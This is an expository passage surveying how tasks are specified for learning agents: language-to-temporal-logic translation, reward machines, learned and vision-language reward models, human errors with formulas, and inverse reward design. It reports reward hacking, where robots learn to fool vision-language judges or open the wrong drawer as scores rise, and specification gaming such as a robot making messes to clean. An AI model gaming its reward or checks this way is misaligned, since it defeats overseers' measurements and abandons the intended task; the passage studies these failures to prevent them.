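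Short tasks are much easier. Parac, Ardon and two co-authors had the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B write reward machines for twelve tasks, such as picking up a red, a green and a blue box in that order, with ten runs per task. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's propositions instead of inventing its own, all 120 machines were correct.

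They then trained agents from images using the expert's reward machines, so the results don't include the effect of translation errors. Success rates were 95% to 100% in the grid world, 53% to 98% in robot manipulation and 56% to 93% in the 3D world. The 56% was for picking up three balls in order without picking up a box. Perfect labels would have raised it only to 58%, so the main difficulty there was learning the behaviour.

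*ARM-FM* (2025) also has a model write the reward machine from a description of the task and a picture of the scene. Each machine state comes with an English description, and the policy receives an embedding of it. The agent can therefore reuse what it learned in one state when another has a similar description.

A language model can also skip the specification and write the reward function as code. Eureka and Text2Reward, both cited in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), work this way. Code can use any variable in the simulator and give partial credit at every step, which makes learning easier. But code is harder to check than LTL formulas, because no program can determine whether two arbitrary pieces of code are equivalent, as one can for LTL. Researchers usually have to train an agent and watch what it does. A weighted sum of bonuses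 and penalties can have the same faults whether a person or a language model chose the weights.

### Wrong translations and unclear commands

The command "If you are carrying glass, move slowly" should translate to □(glass ⇒ slow). *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that language models did well on most requirements but often reversed the if-then in one of them. Reversing this command gives □(slow ⇒ glass), which lets a robot move fast while carrying glass and forbids it to move slowly otherwise. A planner would satisfy this formula as reliably as the correct one. The controllers that Bayat and colleagues tested had a perfect satisfaction rate, but a controller built from a wrong translation could also have one if it were tested against the same wrong formula.

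Omissions are just as hard to notice. Another requirement says that only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. The models often included the rule for the speaker or the rule for the listeners, but not both. A formula with a missing rule is easier to satisfy, so the error doesn't show up during planning or training.

Software can reject a malformed reward machine, and a planner can report that a formula is impossible to satisfy. Neither check detects a well-formed, achievable formula that doesn't match the command's meaning.

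A command can also be so ambiguous that even a perfect translator would not know what the speaker meant. If there are two branches of Starbucks nearby, "go to Starbucks" doesn't determine which one, and Lang2LTL picks one at random. In the 2017 data, the meaning of "north" depended on whose point of view the speaker had taken. Better training can fix a wrong translation when the sentence contains everything the translator needs, but resolving an ambiguous command requires information from outside the sentence.

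Tests of translation accuracy often don't separate misunderstanding a sentence from choosing a different reasonable reading of an ambiguous one. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses a benchmark that accepts only the meaning the expert intended, so it counts both as errors. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers formulas about what groups of agents can achieve, requires all admissible readings to appear for some requirements. Accepting only the intended meaning underestimates how well a model understands English. But it is closer to what matters for a robot that acts on a single reading without asking, because the user gets the wrong behaviour in both cases.

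### Asking, keeping several readings and using context

Bayat and colleagues have the user approve each translation before the system builds a controller. Fixed rules turn the formula back into English, for example by writing "always" for □. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves the rule-based version, which follows the formula exactly. In the glass example, the user would read that whenever the robot moves slowly, it is carrying glass. The check helps only if the user notices that the condition and the result are reversed. The team has not yet measured how often users catch such errors.

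A robot can also ask the user to clarify the command itself, as it does through dialogue in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding* (2019). The user's answers also improve how the robot parses later commands and connects phrases such as "red can" to objects. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user when two places match the same description.

Instead of settling on one reading, a system can keep several and let feedback decide between them. In the 2014 work on reward and punishment, the agent assigns a probability to every possible task and starts on the most likely one. After each action, the trainer can reward it, punish it or do nothing. The agent assumes that the trainer reacts to about 30% of its actions and misjudges an action 10% of the time. A punishment is then nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Suppose the agent gives one reading a probability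 of 0.7 and another 0.3, and takes a step that only the first calls for. If the trainer punishes that step, the first reading drops to

(0.7 × 0.03) / (0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.27) ≈ 0.21,

and the agent switches to the second task. The evidence for this method is preliminary, since one of the researchers was the only trainer and gave just seven training commands in a simple simulated home. It also corrects a mistake only after the agent has begun to act on it, which is too late if the first step breaks something.

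Context can reveal preferences that a command doesn't state. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, a system that looks only at the choice might infer that the customer likes expensive flights. But the customer didn't ask for "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline mattered more. Their model keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which has one weight for each of eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. After every command, it updates the distribution using both the flight the customer meant and the words they used.

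Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from pairs of people playing a flight-booking game, in which one player had secret preferences and the other had to book flights. They then tested how often the model's estimate of those preferences picked the best of three flights in new situations, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The estimate was right 52.8% of the time when based only on the choice of flight, 57.8% when based only on the wording, and 59.1% when based on both. The last figure is about as good as knowing three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the rest. Lin and colleagues suggest that a system could use its remaining uncertainty to decide when to ask a question, but they leave this to future work.

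## Learning to recognise the goal states an instruction describes

The command translators choose among reward functions built from parts such as blockInRoom, which a programmer has to write first, and *Programmable Agents* needed a hand-written verifier. Such a program is easy to write for "take the chair to the blue room" but much harder for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", because the L can be anywhere, point in any direction and have blue blocks lying around it. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) use the L-shape instruction to argue that a system should learn from examples to recognise the states that fulfil an instruction.

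### Two networks that train together

Their method, AGILE, trains a policy and a reward model at the same time. Given an instruction c and an image of a state s, the reward model D(c, s) estimates the probability that s fulfils c. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts for one episode. The program stores every state the agent visits, together with the instruction.
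2. The reward model trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The positives come from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with goal states. The negatives are the agent's own stored states.
3. The agent earns 1 at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy.

The positive examples are single states, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach them. Using the agent's own states as negatives also makes the reward model somewhat harder to exploit. If the agent finds a wrong state that earns a reward, that state soon appears among the negatives, and the reward model learns to reject it.

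### When success counts as failure

The same labelling becomes a problem once the agent is competent, because its successes are also labelled as negative examples. Suppose ten goal states are equally common in the dataset, and the agent spends 30% of its time in one of them. That state makes up 10% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, so a well-trained reward model gives it a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. This is below 0.5, so the agent no longer gets a reward for correctly reaching that state, and its policy gets worse.

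Bahdanau and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking the agent's states by D(c, s) and discarding those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be real successes. Keeping only the lowest-scored 25% worked best. A batch of 128 negatives then requires 512 of the agent's states. (The printed pseudocode has 1 − ρ where it needs ρ, the share to keep, and would leave only 43.)

The agent's behaviour may explain why such a low share worked best. An agent that reaches its goal in eight steps and stays there for the other 22 spends 73% of the episode in goal states. When the team kept a larger share, training progressed faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few states also has a drawback, because the discarded ones include near misses, from which the reward model could learn the most.

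### Instructions in a grid of blocks

The experiments use a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent can pick up and drop blocks of three shapes and three colours. The first task has 990 instructions in a formal language, one of which means "put a red circle north of a blue square". The reward model has to infer from the examples that "north of" here means directly above.

The AGILE agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent that received the true reward, and also practised predicting rewards, reached 99.9%. Without that extra practice, the agent with the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the reward model's early mistakes helped. During the first 20 million steps, its false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, so the agent could earn rewards for rough attempts before the standard became stricter. False negatives stayed below 3%.

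The agent did as well on the 10% of instructions held out from training as on the rest. These were probably new combinations of familiar words, like the held-out targets in *Programmable Agents*, since the whole language has only about a dozen words. The main network's structure followed the grammar of each instruction, but a version that read the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%.

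AGILE needs many examples. With 8,000 goal states, the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and it needed about 130,000 to reach its best performance. A program generated these examples, but a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 361 hours to produce 130,000.

Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for the second task, building shapes. The 36 instructions name a shape, such as a line or a circle, and sometimes a colour. About 390 million states fulfil these instructions, and the reward model was trained on 100,000 of them. People judged the final state of 200 episodes and found the correct shape in 58%. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the other colour got in its way.

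The team trained ten pairs of policy and reward model and kept the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own reward model. This is a realistic way to choose when no true reward exists, but it can favour a reward model that gives reward too easily.

### What to do and how to do it

A reward model describes what the agent should achieve rather than how, so it might carry over to a changed world better than a policy does. To test this, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. The policy's success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although nearly all of them were still possible. The team then froze the reward model and trained the policy further in the changed world, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward model was therefore still useful, but measuring how much of the remaining gap it caused would require retraining the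 policy on the true reward.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tested the same idea in 76 simulated houses, with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bathroom". They learned rewards from ten demonstrations per task. Their method computes the best policy for the current reward, then raises the reward for states that are visited more often in the demonstrations than under that policy and lowers it for states that are visited less often. For comparison, they also trained a network to imitate the correct actions directly, called a cloned policy.

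| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward from demonstrations, exact planning | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward from demonstrations, trial and error | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Reward from demonstrations, trial and error with shaping | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Reward network trained on true rewards, trial and error with shaping | 58.9% | 57.5% |

The first two rows support the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. But the planner had a complete model of each new house, while the cloned policy had to act there without practice. When the agent had to learn by trial and error, the advantage disappeared unless shaping helped it explore. Calculating that shaping also required a model of the house.

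The last two rows show that exploration was only part of the problem. The rewards learned from demonstrations contained small, meaningless variations. These do little harm to a planner that can see the large reward at the goal, but they mislead an agent that has never reached it. A common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

### Vision-language models as reward models

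A vision-language model has already learned from internet data what cups and drawers look like, so it can judge a robot's video without 130,000 new examples. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes, mostly by asking for a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The team's own model, RoboReward 8B, did best, with an average error of 0.67. To train it on failures without filming any, they paired videos of successful robots with instructions the robots had not fulfilled.

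They then trained a physical robot arm with rewards from different sources and tested each policy 20 times per task.

| Source of reward | Average error of the scores | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| A person | – | 75% | 90% |

Policies were better when the scores were more accurate, as in the team's simulations. The person gave only a success or failure label, so the gap between the last two rows reflects a difference in the kind of reward as well as in its accuracy.

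Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, found that the smaller 4B version of RoboReward often gave the top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, a weakness that average error doesn't reveal. Their own reward model, Robometer, learned partly by comparing pairs of videos, including real failures. On one task, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward.

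Liang and colleagues also tested failure detection on 100 recorded attempts, 70 of which had failed. Robometer's average F1 score was 0.81 and GPT-5 mini's was 0.33. F1 combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of attempts it flags that did fail. If failure is the class being detected, as the test's name suggests, calling every attempt a failure would score about 0.82. Robometer's result therefore doesn't establish that it can distinguish failures from successes.

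Accuracy also depends on which images the model receives. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had closed a tap. It was right 42% of the time from the current image alone and 100% when it also received reference images, including one of the finished task. Even with good references, when the arm was far from its position in the reference, the model reported success in 20% of both successful and failed cases, so its answer did not help distinguish them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore query the model only on the image most similar to the reference.

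### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Unlike AGILE's reward model, a vision-language model usually stays fixed while the agent trains, so nothing corrects the mistake if the agent finds a wrong state that earns a reward.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The robots reached a 50% success rate on seven tasks with GPT-5 and on five with Gemini. In most of the failures, the model predicted high progress although true success was low. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and the robots learned to produce images that caused these errors.

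The team's own model, SOLE-R1, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its training data included many failed attempts, and a version trained only on near-perfect attempts was much easier to exploit. SOLE-R1's remaining failures more often came from rewards too weak to learn from, for instance because the model missed a brief contact.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, observed the same exploitation in a simulated assembly task, where the reward from the model kept rising but the agent never succeeded. To prevent this, they rewrite the instruction until the model stops accepting unfinished attempts. On clips from three demonstrations of moving a can, the model accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips with the original instruction and none with the rewritten one, but it then missed 31.2% of the finished clips.

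Extra false negatives are often worth accepting to avoid false positives. The model's errors depend on the image, so an agent can seek out false positives, whereas a false negative only withholds a reward. But the count of zero false positives comes from the same clips that guided the rewriting, so it doesn't rule out false positives in states that no demonstration contains. *VLAW* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, where AGILE used 0.5.

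### When success and error rise together

Exploitation is harder to notice when true success rises than when it stays at zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which a simulated robot has to open the middle one of several drawers. Training with Robometer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but failures in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the true result raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

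The pattern was similar on a physical robot. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true result.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard formula. When training maximises the reward r minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each episode by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. While optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but 0.32 over all episodes, because most failures achieve very little. Both outcomes therefore became more common at the expense of those other failures.

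Stronger optimisation favours the episodes with the highest scores. Suppose every success scores 0.64, while half of the wrong-drawer failures score 0.90 and half score 0.32, which keeps their average at 0.61. If all other failures score 0.18, the formula gives the following rates.

| Strength of optimisation, 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 29% | 26% |
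| 5 | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 15% | 84% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% |

A designer who watched only the success rate would see it improve up to a strength of 5, although by then the robot opens the wrong drawer more often than the right one. Luo and colleagues observed the later decline in success in a simpler setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In the two runs that concentrated most on high scores, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell. In their main experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased at every checkpoint, so stopping early would have limited the increase but not prevented it.

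The usual accuracy test also misses the problem, because most failures are easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to do before training. The designer runs the initial policy, labels the outcomes and compares the average reward for acting on the wrong object with the average for the episodes that this behaviour could replace. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made it before training in seven. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled episodes, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. But it can't reveal a failure, such as acting on the wrong object, unless someone has thought of it in advance and labelled it.

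They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each episode, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then score 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all episodes. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

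An improving policy can also make a reward model less reliable. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports this for a model adapted to people's preferences about early behaviour, although an extra training objective about how actions change the scene kept the model stable. According to *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), the failures also change, even if the agent trains on the true reward and the vision-language model only monitors it. The model accepts fewer failures in total but a larger share of those that remain. For example, it might accept 8 of 80 failures at first and 5 of 20 later, so the share it wrongly accepts rises from 10% to 25%.

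### No formula to inspect

Anyone who knows the notation can tell from ¬b U g exactly which behaviour is allowed, but a reward model comes with no such statement of what it accepts. A designer can only test it on examples and hope that they cover the states the agent will find.

The wording of an instruction doesn't settle what a vision-language model rewards, even though the instruction looks like a specification. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to robots that opened the middle one. In work by Gumbsch and colleagues, one of the rewritten instructions that made the model's judgements more accurate calls a blue stick red, so a person who read it would look for the wrong object.

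Learned reward models also have trouble checking conditions on how the agent reaches a goal. AGILE's reward model evaluates one state at a time, so it can't detect whether the agent touched the table earlier unless the contact left a visible trace. Robometer receives eight frames from each episode, so a one-step contact in an 80-step episode has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any of them.

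The labelling function behind a formula can also be wrong, but a tester can check its labels for "touching the table" against the truth and correct that detector without changing the rest of the task. When D(c, s) is wrong, the network may have misinterpreted the instruction or the image, and its single output number isn't enough to tell which.

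## Writing, checking and inferring specifications

In experiments, people often misinterpreted formulas, even though a formula has an exact meaning that anyone who knows the notation should be able to work out. Researchers with experience of temporal logic made these mistakes too.

### Three formulas that are easy to misread

| Formula | Tempting reading | Run that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
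| red U blue | Red stays on unless blue comes on | Red stays on forever and blue never comes on. This violates the formula. |
| □(request ⇒ ◇grant) | The agent grants requests | Nobody ever makes a request. This satisfies the formula. |
| ◇(red ∧ ○□¬red) | Red is on exactly once | Red is on, off, on again and then off forever. This satisfies the formula. |

Some logics also have a "weak until", whose second part never has to come true, and many people read the ordinary "until" that way. They would think a robot could satisfy ¬b U g without ever reaching the goal.

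The second formula is the standard example of an implication that holds because its condition never occurs, as *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) explains. If the training environment contains no glass, every policy satisfies □(glass ⇒ slow), so a perfect satisfaction rate is no evidence that the robot will slow down when someone hands it a glass.

In the third formula, "eventually" can skip the first red step and apply to the last one. The correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ ○□¬red), which also requires that no step before the chosen one is red.

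### How often people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes in *Little Tricky Logic*. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker explained LTL wrongly and the audience didn't notice. They had 90 students write questions about LTL and answer each other's, then gave three more groups the most revealing questions, set in simple systems such as a panel with three lights. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) later tested more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, including people from a research symposium on temporal logic. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

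| Group | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 students new to temporal logic | 39% | 63% |
| 40 students on a course about autonomous agents | 16% | 23% |
| 24 people from the symposium | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different questions, and the last two also had to handle runs that end, so the table can't be used to rank the groups. But writing was harder than explaining for every group, and the agent's reward depends on what the designer writes.

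The most common writing error in the first study was leaving out an "always". For "whenever red is on, it is off at the next step", the formula red ⇒ ○¬red restricts only the first step of the run, so it needs □ in front. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 read "until" as weak until. In the second study, 14 people, including some from the symposium, made the "exactly once" mistake.

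The 57 students wrote 18 wrong formulas that fitted another reasonable reading of the English, so not every wrong answer came from misunderstanding the logic. For instance, "Blue will turn on" might mean that blue has to be off first. The participants also had no software to show them which runs their formulas allowed. Such software might have caught some of the errors.

### Judging whether a formula rules out failure

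A designer also needs to know whether every behaviour that satisfies a formula is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could judge this. Each person saw 30 pairs of a capture-the-flag map and a formula in signal temporal logic. For each pair, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

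Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They did well on valid formulas, but when a formula allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and then stopped. The bias towards "valid" is dangerous because it leads people to approve faulty specifications.

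Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. This is a concern for systems like the one by Bayat and colleagues, where the user approves an English version of the formula. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

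Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve the results by having people show their work. Their 55 participants each judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw trajectories meant to satisfy the formula, either three winning ones before answering "valid" or one losing one before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected trajectories that didn't satisfy it. Accuracy was 67% with this feedback, 66% without it and 62% in a control group that only gave answers, but these differences are not significant. Guessing gives 50% with two possible answers instead of three, so the higher scores don't mean that these participants did better than those in the earlier study.

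In this exercise, one losing trajectory that satisfies a formula proves it faulty, but three winning ones don't prove it sound. People who wrongly approved a faulty formula were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it than people who rejected it. They had understood the formula well enough to follow it but had not found a losing trajectory. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for losing trajectories by generating ones with a low robustness degree, which only just satisfy the formula, but they have not tested this.

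### Tuning rewards by trial and error

People who write rewards usually check them by training an agent and watching the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, among other teams asked how they had designed their rewards, all eight that described their process had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

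Booth, Knox and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning design a reward. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

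One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. These rewards seem to rank the states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to eat has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it becomes thirsty first, it loses 1 at every hungry step until it gets back to the water.

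Of the 30 participants, 25 wrote a reward whose best policy was correct when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. Most participants rated how good each state was, as in the example, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have avoided the problem, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants chose something more complicated.

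A reward can also suit only the algorithm it was tuned on. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test, since one better result was enough. Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a computer experiment that ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learning agent did the task after training on each. The rankings for discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

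All of this comes from one small grid world, and the error rates can't show whether rewards are harder to write than formulas, because the tasks were different. LTL could not express the grid world's task directly, because a formula is only true or false and an agent can avoid hunger for more or fewer steps.

### Recovering a formula from demonstrations

A person who can't write the right formula may still be able to demonstrate the task. In 2017, Littman and colleagues listed inferring specifications from behaviour as future work. The same year, Kasenberg and Scheutz published *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, which describes a method that searches for short LTL formulas that explain the demonstrations.

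It isn't enough for a formula to be true of every demonstration, because a formula that allows any behaviour at all passes this test. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues therefore ask how much better than chance the demonstrations satisfy a formula. Let n be the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy the formula, and q the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. When p is above q, the formula's score is

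n[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

and its likelihood is proportional to e raised to this score. Suppose someone demonstrates the task of reaching a goal without touching the table ten times, and brushes against the table once on the way. With made-up values of q, the scores might be as follows.

| Formula | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ◇g | 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
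| ¬b U g | 0.9 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| Follow one of these ten routes | 1 | 0.0001 | 92.1 |

The formula ¬b U g ranks above ◇g despite the failed demonstration, because a random agent rarely satisfies ¬b U g. But the last formula, which only lists what the person did, ranks above both, so the search has to exclude such formulas or penalise complexity. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) restricts the search to combinations of statements about what must always be true, what must eventually happen, and in what order. In tests that included setting a real table, the inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the correct ones.

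Several simple formulas can still fit the same data equally well:

- If every run ends at the goal, ¬b U g and □¬b ∧ ◇g are true of the same runs, so the data can't show whether the ban on b should continue afterwards.
- If no demonstration involves glass, □(glass ⇒ slow) fits them all, and so does □(glass ⇒ ¬slow).
- If the office has only one door, ◇office and ◇(door ∧ ◇office) fit the same runs. In a building with a second entrance, an agent that follows the longer formula might make a pointless detour.

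More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, but a well-chosen question can. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes this approach for LTL on finite runs. For the first pair, the learner could show a run that continues past the goal and then touches the table, and ask whether it is acceptable. The person judges only one run and doesn't need to know any logic. But no question can separate the two office formulas if the learner may ask only about runs that are possible in the environment. The demonstrations may also be unclear, a problem that *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses.

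### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a reward that the designer has already written. The paper assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The reward is then evidence of the designer's preferences only about things that the environment contained.

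In this model, an episode's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of terrain. Let w be the weights the designer wants, and φ the average feature counts of an agent that follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes this reward is proportional to exp(βw·φ), where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

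Suppose the training map has a dirt path to the target and a shortcut across five grass cells. Reaching the target is worth 1. The designer can write a reward that penalises grass, which makes the agent take the path, or one that ignores grass, which makes it take the shortcut. The designer chooses the reward that penalises grass.

1. If each grass cell truly costs 0.2, the path is worth 1 and the shortcut 0. With β = 3, the designer makes this choice with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95.
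2. If grass truly doesn't matter, both routes are worth 1, and the probability is 0.5.
3. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the choice raises the probability that grass matters to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66.

Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which was not on the training map. Neither reward could have led the robot into lava there, so the designer would have been equally likely to choose the same reward whatever lava's true value. A weight of 0 for lava in the written reward is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless.

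Suppose the true weight of lava is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5. On the new map, a short route crosses one lava cell and is worth 1 plus the weight of lava, while a detour is worth 0.8. An agent that takes the written reward literally values the short route at 1 and crosses the lava. Uncertainty alone doesn't change this, because the short route is still worth 1 on average. To avoid the lava, the agent must also be cautious, for example by judging each route by its worst plausible value. The short route then scores −4, and the agent takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unknown terrain were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and expect that asking the designer further questions will be important.

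Tests of the method used grid worlds where lava appeared only after training, and cautious agents entered it less often than literal ones. In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each cell. The method still worked well when the written reward was calculated directly from these numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

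The researchers picked the rewards in these experiments themselves or drew them at random, so the results don't test the assumptions about human designers. Booth and colleagues' study supports one of them, since at least 11 of its 30 participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts but not in harder ones. But many of those participants made the same mistake of rating states one by one, whereas the 2017 model treats design errors as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to future work. The method also fails if no weighted sum of the chosen features comes close to what the designer wants.

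Designers can leave fewer gaps by using more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines them into one probability distribution over the true reward.

### Reading a formula with the same caution

The same reasoning could apply to formulas. If a designer wrote ¬b U g for a room without lava, ¬(b ∨ lava) U g would have led to the same behaviour there, so the designer may have meant either. A cautious robot could try to satisfy both.

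But a rule that orders the robot to cross any lava it meets would also have made no difference in that room, and no behaviour satisfies every such candidate once there is lava. The robot would need to limit the candidates, for instance by allowing them to add bans but not new duties. It would also need to notice the lava. A labelling function that reports only b and g has the same weakness as the classifier in the grid world, because it forces everything new into the old categories.

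Another advantage of adding only bans is that the robot never replaces the written task with its own guess, because any run that satisfies ¬(b ∨ lava) U g also satisfies ¬b U g. However, the robot may take longer or riskier routes, or find no route at all. If lava surrounds the goal, the robot can't satisfy the stricter formula and has to ask the designer which formula applies.

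## Agents that satisfy the specification but miss the intention

An agent optimises the specification it receives, so if the specification leaves something out, the best policy under it may be one that nobody wants. Specification hacking means satisfying a specification as written without doing the task its author intended.

To tell specification hacking from other failures, an observer must check whether the robot's wrong behaviour satisfies the formula. For example, an arm that satisfies ¬b U g by avoiding the table until it reaches the goal, but breaks a lamp on the way, has hacked the specification.

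| Failure | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Specification hacking | The behaviour satisfies the formula, but the designer rejects it |
| Labelling error | The recorded labels satisfy the formula, but the true ones don't |
| Faulty reward | The policy with the highest return satisfies the formula less often than another policy would |
| Unfinished learning | The policy falls short of the formula, and a better policy would also earn more |

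More training can fix failures caused by incomplete learning, but it makes specification hacking more likely because a stronger learner has a better chance of finding a loophole.

### A robot that makes messes

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, and therefore makes messes to clean up. Suppose each cleaned mess is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. In a room with one mess, a robot that cleans it up at the first step and then stops has a return of 1. If it then keeps tipping over a bin and cleaning up, earning a reward every two steps, its return is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3.

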